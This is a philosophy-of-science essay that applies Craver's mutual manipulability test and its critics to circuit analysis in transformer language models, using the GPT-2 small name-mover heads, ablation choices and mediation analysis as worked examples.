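Craver's 2007 test, mutual manipulability, comes from the practice of neuroscientists. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), restate it. To establish that a part *X* and its activity φ belong to the mechanism for a system *S*'s ψ-ing, it is enough that:

1. *X* is part of *S*;
2. in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to *X*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing;
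3. in those same conditions, some change to *S*'s ψ-ing changes *X*'s φ-ing.

Craver spelled out the last two conditions with James Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention. Such an intervention on one variable may affect another only by way of the first, and by no other route. If $do(\varphi = \varphi_1)$ stands for an ideal intervention that sets φ to the value φ₁, the conditions are

$$\text{(CR1)}\quad do(\varphi=\varphi_1)\;\Rightarrow\;\psi=f(\varphi_1) \qquad\qquad \text{(CR2)}\quad do(\psi=\psi_1)\;\Rightarrow\;\varphi=g(\psi_1)$$

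The functions $f$ and $g$ must not be constant, because otherwise nothing would change. In bottom-up (CR1) experiments, the experimenter changes a part and observes the whole, while in top-down (CR2) experiments, the experimenter activates the whole and observes a part.

Craver describes three kinds of experiment, and each has a close counterpart in work on networks.

| Experiment | In the worm | In a network | Condition |
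|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | silence a touch neuron, tap the head, see whether the worm still backs away | ablate a head, see whether the model's margin for the right answer falls | CR1 |
| Stimulation | drive the neuron with a current, see whether the worm backs away | patch in the head's activation from another prompt, or amplify it, and see whether the answer shifts | CR1 |
| Activation | tap the head and record the neuron as the worm backs away | change the prompt and record the head | CR2 |

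In an activation experiment, the experimenter triggers the phenomenon through its normal causes. In brain imaging, for example, the experimenter gives a person a task and measures blood flow. *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009), a blog post on Craver's scheme, points out that the scheme includes no purely observational experiments, because even in activation experiments the experimenter supplies the task or stimulus. Craver's earlier *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (2002) calls one of its three strategies "additive", alongside activation and interference. The label suits adding a multiple of a vector to a network's activations.

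Craver's 2007 book also mentions deprivation experiments, which suppress the behaviour of the whole and look for changes in the parts. He left them aside because neuroscientists rarely do them, but interpretability researchers do them routinely. For example, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sentences with three unrelated names, so the model had no repeated name to discard.

Some neuroscience experiments closely resemble activation patching. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle's group vibrated the skin of monkeys' hands and found neurons in the touch area of the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster. They then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses delivered directly to those neurons, and the monkeys compared the frequencies about as well as before. The earlier recordings satisfied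 CR2, and the electrical pulses satisfied CR1.

Mutual manipulability is only a sufficient condition for relevance. Craver gave a separate condition for irrelevance, under which a part is irrelevant if one can change neither the whole by changing the part nor the part by changing the whole. If only one of these is possible, the question stays open. Craver did not always follow this rule. Blood flow rises in a brain region when a person does a task, but he excluded it from the mechanism because preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task. Baumgartner and Casini point out that he was treating failure in one direction as enough to show irrelevance. They and others also object that the top-down half of the mutual manipulability test is incoherent, because one cannot intervene on a whole without also intervening on its parts. The 2021 paper revises the test in response.

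For networks, Craver's informal practice is more useful than his official condition. He calls blood flow a sterile effect, meaning a change that accompanies the phenomenon but contributes nothing to it. Networks have many possible sterile effects. For example, a probing classifier may predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. The probed layer would then satisfy CR2, the top-down test, without helping to produce the refusal. The official condition could never rule out such a layer, because it also requires the top-down test to fail.

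A mechanism may also extend beyond an organism's body. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, test whether whirls in the water, from which some fish seem to draw energy, are part of the mechanism for swimming or just a helpful condition. For the top-down half of the test, they cite recordings which showed that black surfperch shed whirls backwards, which gives thrust, while bluegill sunfish shed them sideways, to little effect. For the bottom-up half, they cite a 2003 experiment in which fish in water with artificial whirls held their place with less muscle activity but did not swim faster. Gillett and colleagues count this as a pass, which is fair if the phenomenon is the effort of swimming but generous if it is swimming speed, as they first define it. Whether a part passes therefore depends on which output one measures, as it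 did for the three invented circuits that all led a model to "Mary".

### One head through all three experiments

Wang and colleagues published all three kinds of results about head 9.9, one of the three name movers, though some of their figures cover the name movers as a group.

The activation result is the clearest. The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name across sentences with many different names. The heads' activity therefore changes with the answer from prompt to prompt, which satisfies CR2.

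In one stimulation test, the researchers supplied names to the name mover heads, which copied them over 95% of the time. This shows what the heads contribute, but CR1 concerns what the whole model does. An intervention one step upstream gave a stronger result. Inverting the S-inhibition heads' position signal changed the margin for "Mary" from 3.55 to −0.99, so the whole model changed its answer. However, the intervention acted on all the heads that read the signal, not only on head 9.9.

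The interference results differ on how much the name movers matter. Wang and colleagues identified these heads by replacing one head's output at a time along its direct path to the final scores, while holding the other heads at their usual values. In this test, head 9.9 mattered a great deal. When they instead ablated all three name movers and let the rest of the network respond, the margin fell by only about 5%, because the backup heads took over.

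Human kidneys pose the same difficulty. Craver, Glennan and Povich observe that either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. Removing one therefore makes no measurable difference unless the system is under strain, yet both are plainly parts of the mechanism. Craver and colleagues conclude that redundancy is one reason their test cannot be a necessary condition for being a component.

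Holding the other heads fixed during ablation keeps the network closer to its normal state than letting them react, because the backup heads mostly do little in ordinary use and ablation brings them in. This matters because critics may object that the test is supposed to apply "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", and nobody freezes a network's heads in ordinary use. Freezing them also matches a procedure in Woodward's theory, described by Baumgartner and Casini, in which one tests whether a route from cause to effect carries any influence by blocking the other routes and then intervening. By that standard, 9.9 contributes to the answer. The 5% figure instead measures how much the model's performance depends on having the name movers at all.

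### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their circuit as a whole rather than one head at a time. Let $G$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $F(K)$ the average margin for the right name when only the components in $K$ run normally and an average value replaces the output of every other component.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit alone to do about as well as the network:

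$$|F(G) - F(C)| \approx 0$$

*Completeness* requires the two to stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(G \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

*Minimality* requires each member to make a difference in some setting. For every component $v$ in $C$, there must be a subset $K$ of the remaining members such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \gg 0$$

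An invented network shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose heads A and B do the same job, so that the margin is 4 with either or both and 0 with neither. A circuit containing only A is faithful, since $F(G)$ and $F(C)$ are both 4. But it fails the completeness test, because removing A from both the circuit and the network lowers the circuit's margin to 0 while B keeps the network's at 4. Adding B makes the circuit complete. The circuit is also minimal, even though ablating A alone changes nothing, because if the removed set $K$ contains B, also removing A lowers the margin from 4 to 0.

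The subset $K$ in the minimality criterion therefore solves the kidney problem. The philosopher Couch proposes something similar in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), as an alternative to Craver's account of which parts are relevant. According to Craver and colleagues, Couch's proposal builds on J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes and counts a component as relevant if it is a necessary part of some collection that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if the component isn't sufficient by itself and other collections would also do. Head A qualifies because it is a necessary part of the collection that lacks B. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing, partly because it may handle redundancy, but think it still needs to be combined with an account of the experiments.

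The real circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's margin. Nainani and colleagues later got a gap of 0.36 on sentences of the original kind. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads and found small gaps. When they searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole of the model's margin. They had also built a smaller circuit without the backup heads, which was more faithful than the full one but much less complete, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would have chosen the wrong circuit.

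| Criterion | What the experimenter ablates | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | everything outside the circuit | the circuit is enough for the behaviour, with average values everywhere else |
| Completeness | the same members in the circuit and in the network | the list omits no component that can stand in for a missing one |
| Minimality | one member, after removing some of the others | each member can make a difference |

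All three are interference experiments in Craver's sense, so they test only part of one half of mutual manipulability. None of them tests whether stimulating a component can bring about the right answer. Nor does any of them record a component while the prompt changes, so CR2 goes untested. Wang and colleagues did study what the heads attend to, but that evidence appears in their description of the circuit and does not affect its scores. A later researcher who automates the search for circuits and reports only these scores, or faithfulness alone, leaves that evidence out.

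Faithfulness is also limited because it is a property of the whole list, so a list of every head in the network would be perfectly faithful. Minimality is meant to exclude unnecessary heads, but it is an easy test to pass. A head passes if its removal matters for just one subset $K$ of the other 25 heads in the circuit, and there are about 33 million such subsets.

### Background conditions

Cutting the current stops a toaster from working, but the generator at the power station is not part of the toasting mechanism. If disrupting something and seeing the toaster stop were enough to show that it is a component, the generator would count as one. Philosophers worry a good deal about this problem. In the debate over whether thinking extends beyond the skull, according to Gillett and colleagues, the fear that everything causally relevant will count as part of the mind is called "cognitive bloat".

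Craver answers by requiring both halves of the test. Stopping the generator stops the toast, but pressing the toaster's lever makes no noticeable difference to the generator, so the generator fails CR2. It also fails the first condition, that a component must be part of the whole, because it isn't part of the toaster. The answer works less well for the protein pumps that maintain the sodium and potassium differences across a nerve cell's membrane. Physiologists usually leave these pumps out of the mechanism for a single nerve impulse. But a cell that fires rapidly lets in more sodium, which makes the pumps work harder, so they seem to satisfy CR2.

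Networks have few components like the generator and many like the pumps. One of the latter is the *embedding*, the table that turns each token into its first vector. If a researcher sets its output to zero, the model fails at every task, including choosing names and addition. The embedding is inside the network, so the condition on parts does not exclude it, but CR2 might still do so.

The weights in the table never change with the prompt, but neither do the weights of head 9.9. What counts is the activity, and the embedding's activity changes with every prompt. Let $x$ be the sentence that ends "John gave a drink to", and $x'$ the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John". Only one token differs. If a researcher patches the embedding's output at that position from $x'$ into the run on $x$, the network has exactly the vectors it would have had on $x'$, and it computes exactly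 what it would have computed. In the notation used earlier for patching scores, with $E$ for the embedding,

$$s_E = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x')\big)$$

This is the entire difference between the two prompts. If the margin is about 3.55 in favour of "Mary" on the first sentence and about as large in favour of "John" on the second, the score is about 7.1. The same derivation works for every task in which the two prompts differ in one token, so the embedding passes both halves of Craver's test with the highest possible score on all such tasks.

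Craver's answer fails for transformers because it relies on a contrast between parts that a task engages and parts whose activity the task doesn't change. A brain or a toaster has both kinds. In a transformer, every component calculates something new from every prompt, so a top-down experiment detects a change in nearly all of them.

One could exclude the embedding by treating the token vectors as the input. In the sideways picture that Craver and colleagues now favour, a process's starting input and final output lie outside the mechanism. Researchers who begin their circuits at the first layer's heads in effect follow this rule. It seems right, because turning "John" into a vector is a step towards any answer about John. But the rule does not help with general-purpose components in later layers. The whole-component circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* probably include many of these,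 since on average they mattered as much to other tasks as to their own.

Comparing tasks can identify components that many tasks need, though this comparison is not part of mutual manipulability. Such components can still belong to a circuit. Calcium is part of the mechanism for transmitter release even though muscles also need it, and a component that serves every task can have a definite job in each. But it cannot explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" if it would have behaved the same way had the model preferred "John". The contrast a researcher wants to explain is therefore a better guide to whether to exclude a component than a general rule about background conditions. When a head does belong to the circuit, it is sensible to report that along with the other tasks that need it.

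Parts that do not change at all pose the opposite problem. Craver and colleagues use the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But one cannot drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not alter it, so it fails both the stimulation and activation tests. They still count it as a part. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this admits too much, since gravity, a moderate temperature and the friction of the road are also standing conditions for cycling. The first condition of the 2007 version could exclude these, because gravity is not part of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues drop that condition in the 2021 paper.

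In a network, the equivalent of the bracket is a component that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt while later components rely on it. Ablation experiments will find such a component if they replace its output with zero, but miss it if they use its average output or its output on another prompt, because those are nearly the same as the original. Many papers mention their choice of replacement only in passing.

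### The replacement value

Researchers can replace an ablated component's output with zero, its average over some set of prompts, or its value on one particular other prompt. Suppose a model's margin for the right name is the product of two components' outputs, $S \times T$. $S$ always outputs 2. $T$ depends on the names, and outputs 2 on the original sentence, 0.5 on average over sentences with three unrelated names, and −2 when the repeated name changes. The margin on the original sentence is 4.

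| Replacement | Drop in margin when one ablates $S$ | Drop in margin when one ablates $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 4 | 4 |
| average over sentences with unrelated names | 0 | 3 |
| value on the sentence with the other name repeated | 0 | 8 |

Replacing activity with zero makes the two parts look equally important. With patching or averaging, $S$ scores zero, because its replacement is identical to the original. These two methods therefore include part of the top-down test, since a component can score above zero only if its activity differs between the prompts and the margin responds to the difference. This weakens the criticism of Wang and colleagues' criteria. The criteria don't involve recording components as the prompt changes, but the averages come from other prompts, so a component that never varies is excluded.

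Wang and colleagues replaced an ablated head's output with its average over sentences from the same templates. This was meant to remove the head's information about the particular names while keeping what is common to all such sentences, for instance that one person is giving something to another. That is reasonable if the question is why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". It also means that the researchers decided what would count as background before the experiment, when they chose which sentences to average over.

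In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders varied the details of the ablation for published circuits, including the two-name circuit, and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. In the invented model, for example, a circuit containing only $T$ is perfectly faithful if one replaces $S$ with its average and useless if one replaces it with zero.

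In Nainani and colleagues' experiment on longer sentences, the isolated circuit had a margin of 3.17 when the right name appeared three times, compared with 1.23 for the full model. If faithfulness means the share of performance recovered, the circuit scores more than 250%, which might look like a success. Wang and colleagues' formula instead measures the gap between the two margins, and that gap is 1.94, larger than the full model's margin.

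An average margin can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 2, and its circuit's are 2 and 4, the averages match even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. Joshi and colleagues draw a related distinction between the average effect of an intervention over many prompts and what would have happened on one prompt. Evidence for the average effect does not establish what would have happened on a single prompt, which one needs to know to explain why a model gave a particular harmful answer.

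### Chance and comparison

Even with a good choice of replacement, some components will look important by chance. If a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at the 5% significance level, about seven will pass even if none of them matters. Testing the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers would likewise give about 475 false positives if no pair matters. Joshi and colleagues compare this to a known problem in brain imaging, citing a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon when they did not correct for the number of tests.

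Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests for this purpose in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. One tests whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Another tests whether the network's output with the circuit removed still depends on the full model's output. If it does, some of the behaviour is located outside the circuit. A third checks for unnecessary connections by comparing the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with that of removing one added at random.

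They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits built into a model by hand matched the ideal properties, and those discovered in trained models, including the two-name circuit, matched them to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits show that a real circuit can pass. But the tests still depend on the choice of ablation, since one has to remove the rest of the network somehow. The first test would also pass the circuit whose errors cancel, because that circuit outperforms its model on exactly half of the prompts.

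Researchers have since asked more often for comparison with a random baseline, with good reason. Joshi and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2025 in which measures of interpretability came out much the same for real and random structure. For example, researchers can give high scores to automatically written descriptions of features even when the structure is random. For circuits, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes a stricter comparison, with the circuits for other tasks, and whole-component circuits did badly on it.

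Joshi and colleagues classify the usual claim that a circuit is a key mediator of some behaviour as a claim about what would have happened on a given prompt. The usual ablations do not establish such claims. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Lin and Liu make a similar demand in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026). For head 9.9, researchers could state that replacing its output with its output on sentences with unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed, lowers the margin for the right name. They could add that ablating it together with the other two name movers, while letting the other heads respond, lowers the margin by about 5%.

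## Does the mutual manipulability test survive its critics?

Woodward designed the ideal interventions in Craver's test for causes and their effects, as part of his theory of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Mutual manipulability applies them to a whole and its parts, and several philosophers argue that this cannot work.

### The incoherence objection

Suppose we want to know whether a falling barometer causes storms. Watching barometers won't settle the question, because a drop in air pressure causes both the fall and the storm. Turning the needle by hand would settle it, as long as the hand affects the weather in no other way. Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention spells out this proviso. As Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote it, *I* is an intervention variable for *X* with respect to *Y* if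 and only if:

1. *I* causes *X*;
2. *I* acts as a switch for the other causes of *X*, so that *X* no longer depends on them;
3. every causal path from *I* to *Y* goes through *X*;
4. *I* is statistically independent of anything that causes *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.

On Woodward's theory, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* changes *Y* while everything off the path between them stays fixed. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it affects *Y* by more than one route. For example, if someone turned a barometer's needle and also seeded the clouds, a storm that followed would not be evidence that the needle's position causes storms.

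Baumgartner and Gebharter's example of a mechanism is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose internal pressure and collapse, which makes the leaf fold. The bottom-up half of Craver's test causes no trouble here, because an experimenter can block the potassium channels and see whether the leaf still folds. The top-down half requires an ideal intervention on the folding that changes the release of potassium, and touching the leaf looks like one.

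However, the folding consists of what the cells do, so anything that changes the folding must also change the activity of at least one cell. The touch could change the folding, which then changes the cells; it could change the cells, which then change the folding; or it could change both by separate routes.

Most mechanists reject the first two options because they deny that wholes and their parts cause one another. Craver and colleagues cite David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence does not cause speaking its first half. That leaves the touch as a common cause of the folding and the potassium release. But then the touch affects the potassium release by a route that bypasses the folding, which violates Woodward's third condition.

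This argument doesn't depend on plants or touching. If it is sound, nobody can ideally intervene on any whole with respect to its parts, so nothing passes Craver's test. If passing is necessary for being a component, no mechanism has any components. If passing is only sufficient, the test doesn't rule out components, but it never identifies one. Felipe Romero also used a common-cause argument of this kind in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (2015). Craver and colleagues point out that a more careful experimenter could usually avoid fat-handedness, but here it is unavoidable.

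Bert Leuridan avoids this problem by treating constitution as a special kind of causation. Touching the leaf could then be an ideal intervention, since it would change the cells by changing the folding. But this view implies a causal loop between the whole and every part, with each acting instantly on something it overlaps, and few mechanists have been willing to accept that.

Piccinini defends Craver in a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, arguing that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so the criticism must be mistaken. He compares these manipulations to pushing a shopping cart. A single push moves both the cart and the groceries, so it makes no sense to speak of separate causal paths to the whole and to its contents. Beate Krickel replies in the comments that Woodward's theory concerns variables, and that the objection requires only that one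 intervention necessarily changes two variables, neither of which causes the other.

Krickel's reply seems right. The cart example is a good reason to be suspicious of "two paths", but it doesn't make the push an intervention that reaches the groceries *by way of* the cart as a whole. Piccinini is also right that scientists touch leaves and record from cells, and they do learn something from it, but the dispute is about what such experiments establish.

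### The repairs and their costs

Woodward later amended his definitions to exempt variables that depend on one another non-causally, as a whole depends on its parts. Touching the leaf then counts as an intervention on the folding. But the touch also changes the cells, so the amended theory implies that the folding causes the cells' activity, a conclusion mechanists wanted to avoid. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the condition that one variable causes another only if some intervention could change the first strictly before the second. The folding and the activities that make it up overlap in time, so they no longer count as cause and effect.

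This version is consistent, but it leaves the experiments providing little evidence that the parts make up the whole. If every top-down intervention changes the whole and the parts together, their correlation might arise only because the interventions are fat-handed, meaning that they affect each separately. Baumgartner and Gebharter treat the fat-handedness itself as evidence. They argue that if researchers keep finding new ways to change the whole, and every one also changes some part, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole.

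Baumgartner and Casini develop the idea into the No De-Coupling theory. On this theory, an activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

- the activities are spatiotemporal parts of the phenomenon;
- every cause of the phenomenon in the model is also a cause of at least one of the activities;
- the second condition would fail if one dropped any member of the set;
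- adding further causes to the model never breaks the connection.

The theory distinguishes constitution from causation and also identifies what is not a component. Both redundant kidneys count as components because each belongs to some minimal set of this kind. A bicycle's bottom bracket does not count, because nothing that makes the bicycle move also changes the bracket.

Its drawback is that no finite number of experiments can show that a connection is unbreakable. Researchers can only keep trying to break it and eventually infer that they won't succeed. The conclusion that an activity is not a component is equally provisional, since the activity might belong to another set nobody has tried.

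In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), Krickel doubts that scientists reason this way. She also objects that such theories cannot distinguish top-down from bottom-up experiments, because every intervention acts on both levels at once. A purely causal model will always fit the results of any single experiment, which raises the question of why anyone should look for a further relation.

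Krickel's own repair divides the phenomenon into stages. Her example is a mouse that has to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. Entering the pool is an early stage of the mouse's navigation, and reaching the platform is a late one. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, takes place in between. The hippocampus is constitutively relevant if some stage of the navigation causes its activity and its activity causes another stage. The mouse's stomach normally isn't relevant, because no stage causes its activity and its activity causes no stage. A stage and a part can be cause and effect because they don't occupy the same stretch of space and time.

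The definition applies to individual events, so it can give odd results. If one mouse has a weak stomach that growls when the mouse swims fast, and the growling affects how it moves, the stomach counts as a component of that mouse's navigation. Researchers have to compare many mice to reach a general claim. The definition also requires the part and the whole to change at different times, so it may miss cases such as a wheel's turning and a car's moving, as Krickel concedes in the discussion of Piccinini's post.

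Craver, Glennan and Povich go further. Their *matched interlevel experiments* do away with interventions on the whole. They rely on the sideways picture of a mechanism, with an input, such as a tap on a worm's head, and an output, such as the worm's backing away. To show that a neuron's firing belongs to the mechanism, it is enough to establish that:

- tapping the head while silencing the neuron alters or prevents the retreat;
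- stimulating the neuron produces the retreat without a tap;
- tapping the head makes the neuron fire as the worm retreats;
- the firing in all these experiments is of the same kind and in an overlapping range.

The first three conditions are ordinary causal experiments on separate stages of a process, so the incoherence objection does not apply to them. The last condition, Matching, is new. Suppose the neuron fires in oscillating bursts when someone taps the worm, but the experimenter stimulates it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. Both are "activation", but a retreat after the steady train doesn't show that the bursts contribute to an ordinary retreat. The amount of activation matters too. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but a light touch only makes it fire faster.

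Craver and colleagues also say that these experiments detect components, which they define as whatever lies *causally between* the input and the output. In the 1950s Hans Reichenbach defined betweenness by probabilities. Roughly, the intermediate event had to make the outcome more likely than the original cause did. Wesley Salmon objected that a ball can go into the goal off the referee's head. The deflection made a goal less likely, but it was part of how the goal happened. Craver and colleagues therefore require a productive process that runs from the input through the component to the output. This definition fits the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the right name's score but still take part in computing it.

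### Is constitution only mediation?

Causal betweenness avoids the incoherence objection, but critics say it abandons the purpose of Craver's test. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new account makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation. The account's conditions are also only sufficient for being a component, so Craver can't use them to rule anything out, including the rise in blood flow during mental tasks.

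They also find "causally between" ambiguous. If it means only that a causal path runs from input to output through the component, Matching is unnecessary, and so is one of the two bottom-up experiments. If it also covers standing conditions such as the bicycle's bracket, the account needs a reason to exclude gravity. If it means that influence actually travels from the input through the component to the output, the four conditions are not enough.

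Baumgartner and Casini support the last claim with an invented causal structure. A neural network version of it has two heads, A and B, and three kinds of prompt. The network should give a certain answer when a cue is present, and head B is on exactly when the cue is.

| Kind of prompt | Head A is on | The network gives the answer | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | if A and B are both on | with the cue present, switching A off removes the answer |
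| 2 | only if stimulated | if A is on | switching A on produces the answer |
| 3 | if the cue is present | if B is on | adding the cue turns A on, and the answer appears |

Head A passes every test, and its values match, since it is either on or off. But the cue never affects the answer through A. The cue doesn't change A on the first kind of prompt, and it changes neither A nor the answer on the second. On the third, A doesn't affect the answer.

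This example fails if we also require both halves of the test to hold in the same conditions, because no single kind of prompt lets A pass both. Craver's 2007 test required this, specifying the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, but the 2021 conditions leave it out. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake by recording a head on one set of prompts and ablating it on another.

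*Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) accepts that the revision removes the incoherence but argues that it also eliminates constitution. It reasons that if a component is whatever lies causally between input and output, then constitutive relevance is just causal mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. It finds that the classic experiments on nerve impulses that satisfy the 2021 conditions establish mediation and need no constitutive interpretation. It attributes mechanists' success to their skill in investigating complicated causal structures at many scales.

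### A head between input and output

A neural network is a good place to test this claim, because its weights give the complete causal graph. Consider an invented network with three nodes. The input $x$ is 1 if the prompt repeats "John" and 0 if it contains three different names. A single head has output $h$, and $y$ is the margin by which the network favours "Mary":

$$h = 2x, \qquad y = x + h + \tfrac{1}{2}xh$$

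Write $y(x, h)$ for the margin when the input is $x$ and the head's output is $h$, whatever the head would normally do. Changing the prompt from 0 to 1 moves the margin from $y(0,0) = 0$ to $y(1,2) = 4$, so the total effect is 4. In mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to formalize, the indirect effect is the change one gets by leaving the input alone and giving the head the output it would have had on the other prompt:

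$$\text{indirect effect} = y(0,2) - y(0,0) = 2$$

The direct effect changes the input and holds the head still:

$$\text{direct effect} = y(1,0) - y(0,0) = 1$$

The repeated name alone adds 1 to the margin and the head's signal alone adds 2, but together they add 4. The extra 1 comes from the term $\tfrac{1}{2}xh$, which is zero unless both are present. The head's share of the behaviour therefore depends on the experiment. If a researcher patches the head's signal into the prompt without a repeated name, the margin rises by 2, which is half of the total. If the researcher removes the signal from the prompt with the repeated name, the margin falls by 3, from 4 to 1, which is three-quarters of the total.

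The same four values of $y$ determine whether the head passes the matched interlevel experiments. Holding $h$ at 0 when $x$ is 1 reduces the margin, setting $h$ to 2 when $x$ is 0 raises it, and changing $x$ from 0 to 1 changes $h$ from 0 to 2. The experimenter uses only values that the head takes in ordinary runs, so Matching holds too. We therefore needed only mediation analysis to show that the head is a component by the 2021 standard.

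The incoherence objection doesn't arise here, because prompt, head and margin are distinct variables. The whole behaviour, preferring "Mary" after a repeated "John", is the relation between $x$ and $y$, not one of the nodes. Baumgartner and Casini similarly argue that tapping the worm's head changes the input to its retreat, but that changing the retreat as a phenomenon would require something like rewiring its brain.

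For a network, the equivalent is changing the weights, for instance by further training. That is easy to do, but any change to how the network maps prompts to answers also changes what at least one component calculates. The original objection is therefore correct about networks, but it doesn't affect circuit experiments, because they don't require an intervention on the mapping.

The No De-Coupling theory is harder to apply. If the margin stands for the phenomenon, a researcher can add a constant to the score for "Mary" after the last layer, which changes the margin without changing any head. This breaks the connection, so no head counts as a component. If the whole run of the calculation stands for the phenomenon, every change to it is a change to some activation. The connection then holds for the set of all activations, relevant or not, and only the requirement that the set be minimal can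 exclude the irrelevant ones.

### What a circuit would lose

If a head belongs to a circuit only because it mediates between prompt and answer, "constitutive relevance" adds no further fact. This seems right for networks. If a researcher knew how every head, alone and in combination, carried the influence of every prompt to the answer, it is hard to think of an experiment that could then show that one of the heads did not belong to the circuit.

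Even if membership in a mechanism reduces to mediation, a mechanistic explanation still has to describe the entities' activities and their organization. We can't tell from an indirect effect of 2 that the head copies names or that heads in an earlier layer control it.

Being unable to show that a part is irrelevant matters less for networks than for brains. Baumgartner and Casini point out that Woodward's procedure of blocking the other paths can show irrelevance. In ideal conditions, they say, a part is a component, in the sense of a link that actually carries influence, if and only if it passes this test. Those conditions are knowing all the paths, being able to intervene on each separately, and keeping the background stable. Biologists rarely have all of this, but researchers with a network's weights have it by default, although the number of combinations to check quickly becomes impractical.

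Dropping the requirement that components be *parts* has a larger effect. Suppose a language model answers an arithmetic question by sending it to a calculator program and copying the result. The calculator lies causally between the prompt and the answer and would pass all the matched experiments. Craver and colleagues might accept the calculator as a component, since they hold that the boundaries of mechanisms often differ from those of bodies. But a researcher who wants to know how the *network* does arithmetic needs to exclude it.

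One can do this by restoring the old condition that a component must be part of the system. Baumgartner and Casini say Craver, Glennan and Povich can't take this option, since they blame the earlier trouble on treating the phenomenon as something a whole system does. But the incoherence came from *intervening* on the whole, and saying which components a network contains requires no intervention.

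Mediation also leaves out components whose output never varies, the network's equivalents of the bicycle's bracket. Researchers can report these components separately, as conditions that the mediation depends on.

Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events and left its extension to types of events for later work. A circuit claim usually covers a class of prompts, so the difference between average effects and effects on a single prompt matters for mediation too.

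### Ablations that change more than their target

Matching has a practical use in networks, where researchers can set an activation to any value they like. Suppose a head's output $h$ is 10 on the prompt of interest and 8 on the contrasting prompt. A later neuron is active only when $h$ falls below 5, and it then lowers the margin:

$$y = h - 8 - \max(0,\, 5 - h)$$

On ordinary prompts the neuron is inactive, and the margin is 2 on one prompt and 0 on the other. Patching in the value 8 lowers the margin by 2. Setting the head's output to zero lowers it by 15, from 2 to −13. Removing the head's output accounts for 10 points of this drop, and the neuron, which has no role in the behaviour under study, accounts for the other 5. A researcher who used only zero ablation would overstate the head's importance and might add the neuron to the circuit.

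By Woodward's definition this ablation is not fat-handed, because it affects the margin only through the head. But it sets the head to a value outside its ordinary range, like stimulating the worm's neuron until it dies. The 2007 conditions don't clearly forbid this, so Matching is an improvement for interpretability research, whatever one thinks of causal betweenness.

Interventions on features can be fat-handed in the strict sense. Suppose two features are directions of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. If only the second is active, with strength 1, and a researcher removes the component along the first, the second drops to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Any effect on the output then comes through the second feature, which the researcher did not mean to change.

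Even a patch that satisfies Matching can put a network into a state that no prompt produces. In the three-node network, for example, the indirect effect depends on $y(0,2)$, the margin when the prompt has no repeated name but the head signals one. Matching allows this combination because it applies only to the component's own activity, whatever the rest of the network is doing.

Researchers can partly check for this problem by recording the later activations during a patched run and comparing them with their range on ordinary prompts. The neuron in the last example would stand out because its value is 5 in the patched run and 0 otherwise. The check is weaker when each activation stays within its usual range and only the combination is new.

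## How do researchers divide a network into parts?

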